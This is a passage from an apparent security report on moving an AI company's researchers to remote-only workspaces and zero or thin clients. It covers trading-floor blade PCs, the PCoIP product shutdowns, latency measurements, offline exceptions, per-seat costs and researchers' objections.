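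CACI's *Archon Client* (2025) calls most of the devices that comply with the scheme costly, complicated and difficult to manage at scale. CACI has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a laptop that is supposed to be easier, but two tunnels, two sets of keys and constant monitoring are plainly more work for agencies than one VPN. Each package also comes with a classified risk assessment that only US government customers can request, so an AI company can read how NSA builds the system but not which weaknesses NSA thinks remain.

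### Why banks moved computers off the trading floor

Banks adopted a similar setup because of heat. On modern trading floors, five computers and ten monitors per person are common, according to the building trade magazine Engineered Systems. Some floors give off more than 30 watts per square foot, while even a crowded office averages 2. Each trader has about 50 square feet, compared with 85 for an office worker, so the heat comes to about 1,500 watts per trader, as much as a typical electric heater, and 170 watts per office worker. The computers account for 60% to 75% of the cooling load, so moving them to another room would take roughly a kilowatt per person off the floor.

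Network Computing's *PC Blades Help Bank Take The Heat* (2004) reports that the German bank WestLB moved its traders' computers into racks for its new Tokyo trading floor. It bought *blade PCs*, computers about the size of a videocassette that slide into a rack. Each has its own processor, memory and hard drive, so the traders didn't have to share. Greg Duncan, who ran technical architecture there, hoped that repairing a PC could become as simple as changing a light bulb.

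The most detailed account by a user is an Information Age interview, apparently from the mid-2000s, with John Bryant of a stockbroking firm. The firm's old PCs were up to six years old and kept failing, so it replaced them with blades. These cost slightly more than the Dell desktops it would otherwise have bought, but the firm was moving offices, and keeping the computers off the dealing floor meant it didn't have to upgrade the power supply and air conditioning there. Bryant said visitors were staggered by the silence. Support staff could see all four of a trader's screens remotely, and if a trader's PC failed, they could switch the trader to a standby machine with the right programs already on it.

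Bryant also wanted more control over data. Unlike the old PCs, the blades had no CD or floppy drives, and the firm used a Windows setting to block USB sticks. That left email as the way to send data out, and the firm recorded all of it. Most of these measures would also have worked on PCs under the desks, but moving the machines put a locked door between the traders and their hard drives.

The interviewer asked whether it was risky for the firm to keep all its computers in one room. Bryant listed the room's protections, including a generator, cameras, swipe cards and gas that puts out fires without harming equipment. He pointed out that a fire on an ordinary floor would have set off sprinklers and ruined every PC there. He answered the concern about fire well, but he said less about an intruder coming in over the network, who would also find all the computers in one place.

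Other banks made the same move for convenience. WatersTechnology's *Wachovia Draws More Blades* quotes a Wachovia executive who sometimes got six weeks' notice to move traders to new desks and sometimes six minutes. WatersTechnology's *Look Sharp* describes Lloyds TSB moving 255 traders in London to a floor that ran on blades. FMLink's *Trends of trading floors* reports that many firms instead put even more PCs under the desks and looked for ways to cool them. Engineered Systems recommends cooling them by blowing cold air up through the floor.

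### Ten screens without a noticeable delay

Ten full-HD screens at 30 frames a second need about 15 gigabits a second before compression. A Tera2 box drives four screens at most, so a trader with ten screens would need three boxes.

Banks seem to have dealt with this by keeping distances short and using dedicated hardware. Wachovia put its blades in cooled closets next to the traders. The network equipment maker Cisco described trading desks that had only very thin clients and KVM extensions, which carry the keyboard, video and mouse signals of a computer in another room. A KVM link with its own cable inside one building adds very little delay and doesn't compete with other traffic.

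Neither Bryant nor WestLB gives a figure for the delay. Bryant's evidence is that the traders asked where the on button was and then carried on as before, which is encouraging but not a measurement. Trades that depend on microseconds don't pass through anyone's screen. Cisco's design puts the automated trading programs in the firm's data centre or at the exchange, and a human trader takes a few tenths of a second to react. Bryant's good results come from people who were in the same building as their computers, since letting staff reach their office PCs from home was only a plan for the future.

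### HP, Amazon and Omnissa drop PCoIP

Vendors are abandoning Tera2 zero clients, which is a more immediate problem for a company that wants them today. HP bought Teradici, the company behind PCoIP, for about $280 million in 2021. In April 2026 it announced the end of nearly everything it had acquired from Teradici. ITdaily's *HP buries VDI ambitions despite earlier acquisition* attributes this to competing protocols, which now deliver similar graphics.

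Other companies with products built on the same protocol are dropping it too. AWS's *PCoIP-based WorkSpaces Personal end of support* attributes the closing of Amazon's PCoIP desktops to HP's decision. Omnissa, which makes the Horizon virtual desktop software, had already planned to drop the protocol, according to Digital IT News' *10ZiG Introduces Omnissa Horizon PCoIP Migration Path*.

| Product | Closed to new buyers | Support ends |
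|---|---|---|
| HP Anyware | 7 May 2026 | 31 October 2029 at the latest, for customers with multi-year contracts |
| HP Trusted Zero Clients | 9 April 2026 | 31 October 2026, with no new updates or patches before then |
| HP's software for Tera2 zero clients | Depends on the hardware vendor | 31 December 2029 |
| Amazon WorkSpaces Personal over PCoIP | 31 July 2026 | 31 October 2027 |
| Omnissa Horizon clients with PCoIP | New versions drop it after a final long-support release, expected in early 2026 | About three years after that release |

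Someone who bought a Trusted Zero Client in March 2026 got about seven months of support, with no more security patches after the announcement. Tera2 devices are supported for longer, but how long a customer can use them depends on the service they connect to. AWS says they can't switch to Amazon's own protocol because PCoIP is built into the hardware, so its customers must replace every device by the end of October 2027, two years before HP's deadline.

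A chip that can decode only one protocol has little software for malware to attack, but it becomes useless when the protocol's owner stops supporting it. A thin client running Linux has more software to attack, but an administrator can install a new connection program on it in an afternoon. Suppliers already sell this flexibility. *10ZiG and Leostream team up after the HP Anyware exit* (Salivio, 2026) describes a partnership that offers HP's former customers new clients and software for reusing their existing hardware. For a company starting now, a small signed Linux system looks like a safer purchase than another single-protocol chip.

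### What would work for AI researchers

Defence contractors are a better comparison for an AI company than spy agencies are, because they are businesses with suppliers and remote staff. *The Role of VDI for CMMC* (2025), from the American defence-industry security group ND-ISAC, recommends virtual desktops for handling sensitive but unclassified government data. The endpoint then carries only encrypted keyboard, video and mouse traffic. According to the paper, a virtual desktop reduces the damage if the endpoint is compromised, but the contractor still has to secure the endpoint and control who logs in.

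Researchers lack the protections that make the older systems work so well. They log in from flats, airports and conferences, where nobody checks the keyboard. Most have no security clearance, and their work isn't labelled with the network it belongs on. A Tera2 box needs a wired connection, so it is nearly useless to someone who travels. It could suit a fixed desk in the company's office, especially in the guarded rooms that some security standards require.

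Researchers also install software all the time, but they can still use a read-only laptop because most of that software belongs in the remote workspace, where the code runs. The laptop only needs a browser, a video-call program and a way to connect. Pixel streaming and browser-based editors suit this setup. A desktop remote editor is a poor fit because some of its extensions run on the laptop, and the company would have to approve each one and build it into the read-only system. If a new version of that system takes three weeks to arrive, people will probably start using their own laptops, which would leave the company worse off than before.

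The gateway couldn't distinguish a completely stateless laptop from an attacker's laptop running a copy of the same system. Device-bound tokens and certificates depend on the key in the laptop's security chip, so the company should keep that key and erase the rest. It's also reasonable to keep saved Wi-Fi passwords for people who travel.

Erasing everything also destroys evidence, as the operating system upgrade on the LastPass engineer's laptop seems to have done, and an amnesic laptop erases everything every evening. To investigate anything afterwards, the company has to copy the laptop's security logs to a server during the session. This requires monitoring software in the read-only system, which gives an attacker slightly more software to attack.

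The clearest gain is for travel. If border officers take a stateless laptop away for two hours, its drive holds no research, and the company doesn't have to decide whether to trust it afterward because the employee can exchange it for another with no files to restore. This works only if staff hand the laptop in without using it, since logging in, even just to check it, would expose the session to any altered firmware.

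SecureView's separate virtual machines may also be worth borrowing, since they would let staff come close to following the NCSC's browse-down advice without carrying two laptops. A hypervisor can run email in one virtual machine and the connection to the research workspace in another. Qubes OS, a free operating system for ordinary PCs, is built on this principle. It needs plenty of memory, doesn't run on every laptop and takes some getting used to, so giving it to 500 researchers at once would be risky. It would be more sensible to start with the administrators who run the management plane, because there are few of them, a break-in on one of their laptops would do the most damage, and they can do much of their work with a browser and a terminal.

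## Latency, poor connections and work offline

If a laptop stores no files, its user has nothing to work on when the connection fails. Even on a good connection, a letter typed into a streamed desktop appears only after the key press has reached the data centre and a new picture has come back. This delay, called *latency*, depends mainly on the distance to the data centre and on how fast the server can compress pictures and the laptop can decode them.

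### From key press to changed pixel

When the researcher types a letter into an editor on a virtual desktop, her keyboard sends the key press to the laptop, which forwards it to the workspace. The editor there redraws its window, and the workspace captures the new picture, compresses it and sends it back. Her laptop decodes the picture and shows it at the next screen refresh, a wait of up to 17 milliseconds (ms) on an ordinary screen.

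Distance adds delay only to the trip out and the trip back, but better engineering can't remove that delay. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. San Francisco and London are about 8,600 kilometres apart, so a signal needs at least 43 ms each way, or 86 ms for the round trip. In practice it takes longer, because cables don't follow the shortest route and the equipment along the way adds delay. In June 2025, Microsoft measured a median round trip of 147 ms between its data centres in California and London.

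thume.ca's *Latency testing remote browsing* (2022), an engineer's account of tests from the year before, gives figures for the other steps. The engineer built a device that sends key presses to a computer and watches the screen with a light sensor. In a browser running on the laptop, a letter took 42 ms to appear. In a browser streamed from a server with a 16 ms round trip, it took 109 ms. The remaining 51 ms went mostly on capturing, compressing and decoding the picture. If the same software streamed from California to London, the total would be about 240 ms, plus whatever the researcher's home connection added.

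| Where the program runs | Delay on any computer | Network round trip | Added by streaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the laptop | 42 ms | 0 | 0 | 42 ms |
| In a nearby data centre | 42 ms | 16 ms | 51 ms | 109 ms |
| Across the Atlantic (calculated) | 42 ms | 147 ms | 51 ms | 240 ms |

The engineer found the streamed browser slightly less pleasant to use but thought many people wouldn't notice an extra 70 ms if it was consistent. Some keyboards add 40 ms by themselves.

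Video game companies have cut the streaming part much further. *Enabling Real-time Neural Recovery for Cloud Gaming on Mobile Devices* (2023) reports that when a game was streamed to a phone over several kinds of wireless network, compressing a picture took about 5 ms and transmitting it took 2 to 4 ms, while the network round trip took 31 to 67 ms. In 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia advertised a delay as low as 30 ms from click to changed pixel on its game service, and a PC Gamer reporter who tried the upgraded service most often measured about 17 ms. A 17 ms delay is possible only within 1,700 km of the server, because light in fibre can't travel further than that and back in the time. Even with faster compression, a company's London staff would still wait at least 86 ms for a response from California.

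### How much delay people tolerate

The best-known response-time thresholds for thin clients come from a 2006 study by Tolia, Andersen and Satyanarayanan, which is now mostly of historical interest. *The Case for VM-based Cloudlets in Mobile Computing*, by Satyanarayanan, Bahl and colleagues, reports its results. On the study's scale, a response within 150 ms is "crisp", up to a second is noticeable to annoying, up to two seconds is annoying, up to five is unacceptable, and anything slower is unusable.

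The 2006 test used a photo editor over VNC, an early pixel-streaming system, on a fast connection with four round-trip times. Of 3,318 interactions, 99% were crisp with a 1 ms round trip, 97% at 20 ms, 82% at 66 ms and 69% at 100 ms. Satyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that photo editing suffers unacceptably at 100 ms. That seems too strong, because more than 98% of the interactions still finished within a second. The scale was also based on general guidelines rather than on feedback from people using the editor.

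VNC adds more delay over long distances than it needs to. *Remote access protocols for Desktop-as-a-Service solutions* (Magaña, Sesma and colleagues, 2019) explains that a VNC client has to request each screen update. With Microsoft's and Citrix's protocols and PCoIP, the server controls when it sends one. A modern desktop should therefore cope better with a 100 ms round trip than the 2006 figures suggest.

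Saving bandwidth can also increase delay. *On the Performance of Wide-Area Thin-Client* (2006) compared six thin-client systems across the United States and found that latency was often the main limit on performance, and that techniques for sending less data often made performance worse. In the thume.ca tests, switching from the H265 video codec to the older H264, which compresses less but works faster, cut the typing delay from 109 to 99 ms.

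Long-distance latency has fallen only slowly. Satyanarayanan and colleagues list a round trip of about 175 ms between Berkeley and Canberra, measured in the 2000s. Microsoft's 2025 figure for California to Canberra was 147 ms.

People tolerate more delay in some tasks than in others. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) summarises the usual guidance that a response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, one within a second keeps a train of thought going, and attention drifts after about ten seconds. It also cites an experiment in which adding 500 ms to every action led people exploring charts to cover less of the data and notice less. A single round trip between London and California adds less than a third of that delay, but software that makes four in sequence before it redraws a chart would add nearly 600 ms.

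### Predicting keystrokes

A terminal over SSH doesn't have to compress images, but the remote machine normally has to return each character before the user sees it. Mosh, a free replacement for SSH sessions, avoids much of this wait by guessing what the remote machine will return and displaying it immediately (Winstein and Balakrishnan, *Mosh*, 2012).

The laptop and the remote machine each keep a copy of the terminal screen. When the user presses a key, the laptop sends it and predicts what the screen will look like. The laptop hides its predictions until the remote machine confirms one, then shows new predictions immediately, underlining the unconfirmed ones on slow connections. After a key whose effect is hard to predict, such as the up or down arrow, it hides new predictions again until one is confirmed. This also stops it from displaying a password that the remote program would have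 hidden.

Winstein and Balakrishnan collected 9,986 keystrokes from about 40 hours of real sessions by six users and replayed them over a 3G mobile connection with a round trip of about half a second. Mosh displayed about 70% of the keystrokes almost immediately. Its median delay was under 5 ms, compared with 503 ms for SSH. Its predictions were wrong for 0.9% of keystrokes, and it corrected each mistake within one round trip.

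The median overstates how fast Mosh felt, because the other 30% of keystrokes took about as long as over SSH. The average delay was 173 ms with Mosh and 515 ms with SSH. Many of the slow keystrokes moved the user to something new, such as the next email, which the laptop couldn't display until it arrived. The 3G network used in the test no longer exists, but the team also replayed the sessions over a wired connection from Massachusetts to Singapore, where the average was 272 ms with SSH and 86 ms with Mosh. That comparison is still useful because much of the delay comes from the distance, which hasn't changed.

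Mosh also sends less text to the laptop than SSH does, which is an advantage for a company trying to keep code off laptops. If a program prints a 1,000-line script, SSH delivers every line, while Mosh can skip ahead to the final screen. Mosh's users therefore can't scroll back through earlier output, although they can page through the file on the remote machine.

### Why a remote editor feels faster

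A remote editor doesn't need to guess, because the laptop already holds the full text of the open file. The laptop inserts each letter, moves the cursor and scrolls without waiting for the workspace, so typing is about as fast as in any local program. In the transatlantic example, this saves her roughly 200 ms per letter.

The drawback is that complete source files reach the laptop. Mosh provides part of the same benefit while sending the laptop only a copy of the screen.

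Searching the project, running a test and opening another file remain slow in a remote editor because they still require the workspace. Typing in the editor's terminal is also slow unless the terminal predicts keystrokes. A coding agent running in the workspace avoids these delays because it reads files and runs commands there. The researcher waits for one round trip when she sends her instructions and another when she reads the result. Staff who delegate much of their typing to agents may find a distant virtual desktop easier to use than the older experiments suggest, though scrolling through the agent's changes would still feel slow.

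### Jitter and lost packets

*Jitter* is variation in delay. Many people can adapt to a steady 100 ms, but find it harder when one letter takes 50 ms to appear and the next takes 400 ms. Dell's *End-user latency* reports that the average delay more than doubled when a remote user had a very poor connection instead of an office network, and some responses took over two seconds. On standard to good connections, nearly all responses took well under half a second.

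Networks also lose packets, the small pieces into which data is divided. SSH uses a protocol called TCP, which delivers everything in order. If one packet is lost, everything behind it has to wait until the sender detects the loss and resends it, and after each failed attempt TCP waits longer before trying again. UDP, the main alternative, leaves the handling of missing packets to the program, so a pixel-streaming program can skip an outdated picture and send the current one.

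Winstein and Balakrishnan tested SSH and Mosh, which uses UDP, on a connection set to lose half of all round trips. SSH's delay averaged 16.8 seconds, while Mosh's averaged 0.33 seconds even with prediction turned off. A company is unlikely to see losses this heavy for long, but a crowded hotel network can come close for a few minutes.

Vendors of virtual desktops have made similar changes. Microsoft's *RDP Shortpath for Azure Virtual Desktop* describes a UDP connection that adjusts its sending rate to network conditions. Where possible, it connects without a relay, which shortens the route. According to Microsoft's *Use RDP Multipath to improve connection reliability to Azure Virtual Desktop*, RDP Multipath monitors several routes at once and switches to the most reliable. Both features need a network that permits UDP, but some hotels and offices allow only ordinary web traffic.

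### Large screens and video calls

Sharper screens can add delay because there are more pixels to compress. In the thume.ca tests, a letter took 95 ms to appear in a small streamed window, 109 ms in a 4K window and 212 ms in a window with about three times as many pixels as 4K. On the laptop itself, window size made almost no difference. The streaming software compressed the whole window each time, even though only one letter had changed. Microsoft's protocol and other older systems first detect which parts changed, which suits text but works less well for video. A researcher with a very large screen can avoid some of the delay by running the remote desktop at a lower resolution, though code will look blurrier.

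Magaña and colleagues recorded office, browsing and video tasks and replayed them over five remote desktop systems, mostly between Spain and an Amazon data centre in Ireland. Browsing produced more traffic than desktop video because the remote machine had to draw and send every animation on the page. This is a drawback for companies that want to follow the NCSC's advice to move risky web browsing off the laptop.

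Video calls suffer most from running inside a virtual desktop. The researcher's video goes to the workspace and then to the call service. Her colleagues' video also goes to the workspace, which decompresses it, draws it in a window, compresses the window and sends it to her. AWS's *Client network requirements for WorkSpaces Personal* recommends an upload speed of at least 1.7 megabits a second for a webcam, which is more than some hotels provide.

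If two colleagues in London call each other from virtual desktops in California, what each says travels to California and back before the other hears it, which takes about 147 ms. The international guideline that Magaña and colleagues cite allows a total one-way delay of 150 ms, so the time added by compression would push the call over the limit. The conversation works better if the call runs on the laptop. The laptop then handles the call's audio and video, but the code stays in the workspace unless someone shares it.

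### Placing workspaces near people

Vendors publish latency limits that help a company decide how far a workspace can be from its user. For Azure Virtual Desktop, Microsoft considers a round trip of up to 150 ms fine for work without video or graphics, and up to 200 ms fine for text. AWS recommends less than 100 ms for the best performance over PCoIP and ends the connection above 375 ms. Its newer protocol, DCV, performs best below 250 ms. These are the vendors' judgements about their products, and neither page reports an experiment to support them.

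By these limits, a Londoner could edit text on a desktop in California, but the 147 ms delay leaves almost no room for the delay her home connection adds. A company can do better without a site in every country. In Microsoft's measurements, a data centre in Virginia is 74 ms from California and 79 ms from London, so one site there could serve staff in both places tolerably well. A site in London is within 40 ms of Microsoft's data centres in Paris, Frankfurt, Warsaw and central Sweden. Staff in Singapore need a separate arrangement, since Singapore is 171 ms from California and more than 220 ms from Virginia.

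Moving a researcher's desktop closer to her makes typing more responsive, but if the desktop is in London and her training run is in California, reading a log still takes a long round trip. The company could copy its code and logs to London, but it would then have to defend a second data centre, possibly under another country's laws. The weights can stay in one place, behind the weight boundary, and the London workspace can request results from there.

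AWS offers a cheaper partial remedy that sends the session to Amazon's nearest entry point and then over Amazon's own network. This can avoid congestion and detours on the public internet, but it can't reduce the latency between London and California below 86 ms.

### Flights, hotels and blocked tunnels

Some aircraft connect through satellites in geostationary orbit, about 35,800 kilometres up. A signal travelling from the laptop to the data centre and back covers that distance four times. Radio waves travel about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so this alone takes around 480 ms. AWS would disconnect a PCoIP session at that delay, and DCV would be beyond the range AWS describes as usable. Low-orbit satellites are only a few hundred kilometres up, and the game-streaming tests, which included one such network, measured round trips of no more than 67 ms. A virtual desktop may therefore work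 well on a flight that uses low-orbit satellites and not at all on one that uses geostationary satellites.

A smaller problem is that many hotel networks show a login page before they let any other traffic through, so even a tightly locked-down laptop needs a browser that can open it. Distance and weak local networks also increase latency in many countries. Treo's *Round-Trip Time*, based on 2026 data from Chrome users, gives 82 ms for websites with Canadian addresses, 305 ms for Kenyan ones and 357 ms for Nigerian ones. These figures are for website visits, not connections to a company's gateway, but they suggest that the latency of an employee's connection from Lagos could already be near the PCoIP limit.

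Some governments also block or slow encrypted tunnels. China and Iran interfere with many VPNs, and a connection that works one day may fail the next. Tools can disguise a tunnel, but using them may break local law, and the employee bears the risk. Before the trip, a company should decide whether the employee will have a lawful connection or won't be expected to work. If the company worries about the country's intelligence service, it may prefer that the employee not work there even if the tunnel works.

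### Outages that stop everyone

A gateway failure stops all 500 researchers from working, whereas a broken laptop stops only one. A session needs the internet connection, the login service, the gateway and the workspace to work at the same time. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four work together about 99.6% of the time. A researcher who works 2,000 hours a year would be without a session for about eight of them. If a shared part such as the gateway or the login service failed for a full day, the company would lose up to 4,000 working hours.

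In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's Virginia region left customers unable to start new virtual machines for hours, though most of those already running kept running. A company that deletes workspaces every evening and recreates them each morning could have had developers with no workspace for hours, a much greater disruption than if it had left them running. Disposable workspaces are more secure, but a company that uses them may want an emergency setting that postpones the nightly deletion.

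Organizations also cause outages deliberately to stop an attack. CISA gave federal agencies about two days to disconnect their Ivanti gateways, and MITRE shut down its whole research network after a breach. Staff who can't work will press for temporary exceptions, such as copying a repository to their laptops. A company can refuse much more easily if it has already arranged another way in. A second gateway from a different manufacturer would help, although it gives attackers another target. Keeping it switched off until two people approve its use would reduce that risk.

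Training runs and coding agents in the data centre can keep running when the user loses their connection. The terminal programs *screen* and *tmux* keep a session alive so that the user can return to it. A researcher with a ten-hour flight can give an agent a long task before boarding, if the company is comfortable with an agent running unattended for that long.

### What each offline exception puts back

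| Answer | What returns to the laptop | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| No offline work | Nothing | Nowhere, though remote jobs continue |
| Approved files with an expiry | The chosen files and any copies that programs make of them | Flights, blocked tunnels, and outages if the files are already there |
| Loan laptop | Only the files and login details for that trip | Theft and border searches |
| Regional workspaces | Nothing, but another data centre may hold the code | Distance, and a regional outage if another site can take over |

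Forbidding offline work is the simplest rule to enforce and probably disrupts work less than it seems. A traveller can still read published papers, write personal notes about non-sensitive matters and answer email. The rule works badly for people who spend weeks in places with poor connections, and they are the most likely to find a way round it.

Files approved for offline work need a way to expire. In one design, the laptop stores the files encrypted, and the company's server issues a key that the laptop deletes after, say, 72 hours. Someone who steals the switched-off laptop a week later can't read the files. Expiry doesn't help against malware that copies the files while they are open, or against border officers who make the owner unlock them before the key is deleted. A thief may be able to prevent the deletion by keeping the laptop offline and turning back its clock, unless the laptop's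 security hardware enforces the deadline.

Limiting the size of the set of files available offline would do little to protect algorithmic insights, because they can fit in a short document. The stolen TSMC material filled only twelve pages. Someone who understands the work has to choose the files by what they reveal. A short note about an unexplained training result may be too sensitive to include, while a draft due for publication next week may be fine. The set should never include passwords, access keys or weights.

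A loan laptop doesn't provide offline access by itself, but it limits what else is stored alongside the files approved for offline use. It contains only what the company put there, without the old chats, saved pages and forgotten downloads that may be on an employee's usual laptop. The company can also give it a temporary login that reaches one project instead of everything the employee normally uses.

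Files edited offline have to go back into the workspace, and malware or an altered file could go with them. It is safest for the employee to submit the edits as an ordinary code change from a clean machine, so that a colleague reviews them before anything runs. This is easy for a few text files but tedious for a whole project, which is another reason to keep the set of files approved for offline use small.

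## What remote-only development costs machine learning researchers

Machine learning researchers already run large training jobs remotely, because these need far more computing power than a laptop has. Remote-only development also moves the rest of their work off the laptop, including editing code, drawing charts, exploring results in notebooks, trying small experiments, and copying numbers into papers and talks.

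Evidence from software companies is harder to apply to machine learning researchers. Web developers who give up working on their laptops get much faster machines in return. Researchers already have faster machines, so remote-only development may mostly inconvenience them.

### The work that is still on the laptop

A *notebook* is a document that mixes code, results and charts and lets the user run one piece of code at a time. It usually runs in a browser, so it moves to a remote workspace more easily than most tools. But a notebook keeps loaded data in memory, which is erased when the workspace shuts down. If a researcher spends 40 minutes loading the logs of a training run and then goes to a long meeting, an automatic shutdown of idle workspaces may force her to load them again. Uber's *Devpod* (2022), an account of the company's remote development system, describes this kind of shutdown,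 which keeps the disk but deletes the running environment. Uber also updates the environments overnight. It acknowledges that some engineers work odd hours or run long jobs, and many researchers do both.

A researcher may redraw a chart fifty times to move a label or change a scale, and under remote-only development each attempt involves a network round trip to the data centre.

A recent laptop can train a very small model in minutes, with no queue. In a data centre, the same experiment needs a share of an expensive chip that a larger job could use. A company therefore has to reserve some chips for small experiments or make researchers wait.

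Researchers also have to move finished figures out of the workspace and into papers and slides, which is awkward if the company has turned off the clipboard and shared drives. Uber listed moving files between laptops and remote machines as something it still wanted to improve. It planned to make the remote drive appear on the laptop, which would defeat the purpose for a company trying to keep files off laptops. Such a company could let staff write papers and slides inside the workspace. It could also approve a project for publication once, so that nobody has to review every later version of a figure.

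### What GitHub, Slack and Uber gained

GitHub (2021) describes moving work on its main codebase, then almost 14 years old, from staff Macs to Codespaces. At first, setup was no faster than on a laptop on a bad day. Downloading the 13-gigabyte codebase took 20 minutes, and the whole setup took at least 45. The application then failed to run because the setup scripts, written over many years, only worked on Macs. GitHub cut the wait to five minutes by downloading only the latest version at first and preparing most of the software the night before. It later cut the wait to ten seconds by keeping a pool of finished workspaces ready.

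Slack, which makes workplace chat software, had a similar problem. Downloading its code took nearly 30 minutes, and running it made laptops "sound like a power generator". Sylvestor George, who led the move to remote machines, gives more detail in DX's interview *Moving Slack's development experience to remote environments*.

| Company | Before | After | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Half a day for a new hire to set up; often 45 minutes to rebuild after a change | 10 seconds for a new workspace | About 600 of 1,000 engineers in August 2021 |
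| Slack | 1 to 1.5 hours for a new hire to set up | About 5 minutes for a new hire; under 90 seconds for a new workspace | Over 90% by January 2022 |
| Uber | Sometimes hours to set up a project away from the office | 2 to 3 minutes for a new workspace; builds 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast | Over 60% by November 2022 |

The times are the most reliable figures here because anyone can check them with a clock. But Uber's new machines looked faster partly because they were compared with poorly tuned laptops. Checking which files had changed got slower on laptops as the codebase grew, until Uber improved their settings too.

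The adoption figures are less clear. In The Changelog's podcast interview *Coding in the cloud with Codespaces*, GitHub's Cory Wilkerson says that 600 engineers had been active on the system in the past 30 days, but according to the episode notes, 600 used it daily. Slack describes its 90% adoption figure as a share of "our engineers", while George says it was 90% of backend engineers.

Almost all the evidence that people got more work done is testimony. Slack's engineers praised their quiet laptops, and one engineer could work on battery for two to three hours instead of one hour. When DX asked George for before-and-after figures, he said that the effects were hard to measure and that most of the evidence was feedback. Wilkerson quotes a senior GitHub engineer's rough estimate that he lost ten hours a month to problems with his local setup.

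All these accounts also come from the teams that built the systems, and GitHub published its account on the day it began selling Codespaces to companies. The earliest users were mostly volunteers, who were more likely to enjoy the change. None of the accounts compares how much similar engineers achieved with and without remote machines. An AI company with 500 researchers could measure the difference by randomly choosing which teams move to remote machines first, then comparing how long those teams and the others take to get from an idea to a first result.

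### Lyft and the early years at Stripe

Remote machines save developers time only if someone else maintains them. At Lyft, the ride-hailing company, a developer in early 2020 could spend an hour or more a week setting up and maintaining a remote machine, according to the description of a talk at QCon, a software conference. Lyft wanted its developers instead to work locally on their own part of the system and share one stable environment for testing.

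The payments company Stripe had that kind of support but kept source code on laptops for years. Made of Bugs' *Stripe's monorepo developer environment*, by an engineer who worked there from 2012 to 2019, explains that people edited code locally and ran it on remote machines. Editing locally let them use any editor and spared staff outside the US a typing delay of more than 200 ms.

Stripe's engineers used a synced workspace, which caused its own errors. An engineer could edit a file and start a test before the new version reached the remote machine. The test then ran on the old code, and the engineer might conclude that a good change had failed. A researcher could abandon a promising idea for the same reason. Stripe solved the problem by making its test command wait until the files matched.

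The engineer gives most of the credit for Stripe's success to the team that maintained the tools, which grew to about a dozen people while the company grew past a thousand engineers. That team focused on one large, fairly uniform codebase, and projects outside it got less help, which caused repeated tension. Research code is usually much more varied because researchers try new libraries and abandon old experiments, so a team of the same size would probably help them less.

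### Cost per seat

Slack doubled its machine costs when it moved everyone from 8 processor cores to 16. Uber claims a much lower price than commercial products but gives no figure. The rough estimates in this table use Amazon's list price for the larger machine Slack chose, which has been about $0.68 an hour in its Virginia region. The other prices and the salaries are assumptions, and a working year is taken as 2,000 hours.

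| Item | Cost per researcher per year |
|---|---|
| Workspace at $0.68 an hour, working hours only | $1,360 |
| The same workspace left on all year | About $6,000 |
| One AI chip for small experiments at $3 an hour, working hours only | $6,000 |
| Six support engineers at $300,000 each, shared by 500 researchers | $3,600 |
| Losing 5% of the time of a researcher who costs $300,000 | $15,000 |

With workspaces that shut down outside working hours, the machines and support cost about $11,000. Many AI researchers cost their employers far more than $300,000 a year, so even a small loss of time could cost more than all the equipment. But if remote development saved each researcher the ten hours a month that GitHub's engineer estimated, that time would be worth $18,000 a year, more than the machines and support cost.

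### The case against it

Most research ideas fail, so a researcher's results depend heavily on how many she can try. Adding a few seconds to each attempt may change what she tries as well as slow her down, much as a half-second delay did in the chart-exploration experiment. If she stops checking odd-looking points because each check is tedious, she may miss the one that mattered, and no productivity measure would show the loss.

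Tools also break, often those that only a few people use. Uber had setbacks with the speed and stability of browser-based editors, and its Android developers had no phone emulator in their remote environment. Emacs users at Slack complained about being expected to use VS Code with the new system. Support teams will naturally fix the most widespread problems first, so a researcher with an unusual visualisation program may wait months for a fix, even though trying unusual things is much of her job.

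Many people also care strongly about controlling their own computer. Wilkerson recalls that his proposal got "a bunch of No" from colleagues at GitHub, who expected lag and lost productivity. He had been sceptical himself. His colleagues were engineers at a company that makes developer tools, so unfamiliarity with the technology doesn't explain their resistance.

Researchers who find remote-only development unpleasant may also leave for competitors. The best ones can choose between several employers, and losing a handful of them could slow a project more than a year of network delays. Nobody in these accounts measured the effect on hiring, but a company would be unwise to assume it is zero.

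Finally, a remote workspace makes it easy for a company to watch its staff. Uber lists the ability to monitor many aspects of the environment and scan disks outside working hours as security advantages. To a researcher, this may look like a record of every failed experiment, every naive question to an AI assistant and every afternoon without a commit. Security records can also easily become useful to managers. In a fairly harmless example, OpenAI uses its security logs of staff prompts and agent actions to see how internal adoption of its coding agent is changing.

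### How a company can answer

Companies have good ways to address complaints about speed and tools. GitHub and Slack let people bring their own settings and use Vim or Emacs over SSH. Uber runs its environments in five regions so typing doesn't feel slow. A remote workspace also lets a researcher run two versions of a project side by side, or get a machine with four times the memory without waiting for a new laptop.

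Wilkerson won people over without forcing them. GitHub created a "Computer Club" whose members promised to give up local development in return for a support team that dealt with their problems quickly. Members who wanted to go back to their laptops had to say so first, which gave the team a chance to fix whatever had driven them away. GitHub also applied some pressure by planning to end official support for developing its main site on Macs that September.

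Persuading researchers to switch is not enough to secure the code, because a thief needs only one laptop. If 90% of 500 researchers switch willingly, the other 50 still have the code on theirs. A company that makes remote development compulsory should expect a worse reception than Slack got, because the rule also applies to people who would never have volunteered.

A company that tries remote-only development before it faces a serious threat can allow exceptions while it fixes the problems that make them necessary. If home connections turn out to be a problem, for instance, it can test a small secure office near where several people live. If the company had waited for an emergency, it would probably just forbid working from home.

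To address researchers' worries about surveillance, the company needs to put limits on its use of logs in writing. It can state who may read the logs and why, keep them out of performance reviews, and delete them after a fixed period. It can't promise to keep no logs, since investigators need them to catch a dishonest employee. Some researchers will find this unacceptable, and I don't expect any policy to change their minds.

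Security experts disagree about how much of this is worthwhile. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that measures that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration were among the most controversial. People on both sides mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would hamper work, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified the disruption. Only one of the study's 20 workshop participants was listed as an expert in AI research, so the people whose work would be most disrupted had little say in the discussion.

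### Workarounds

People who can't do their work within the rules often find a way around them, usually with no bad intent. The workaround can be less secure than the laptop the company was worried about.

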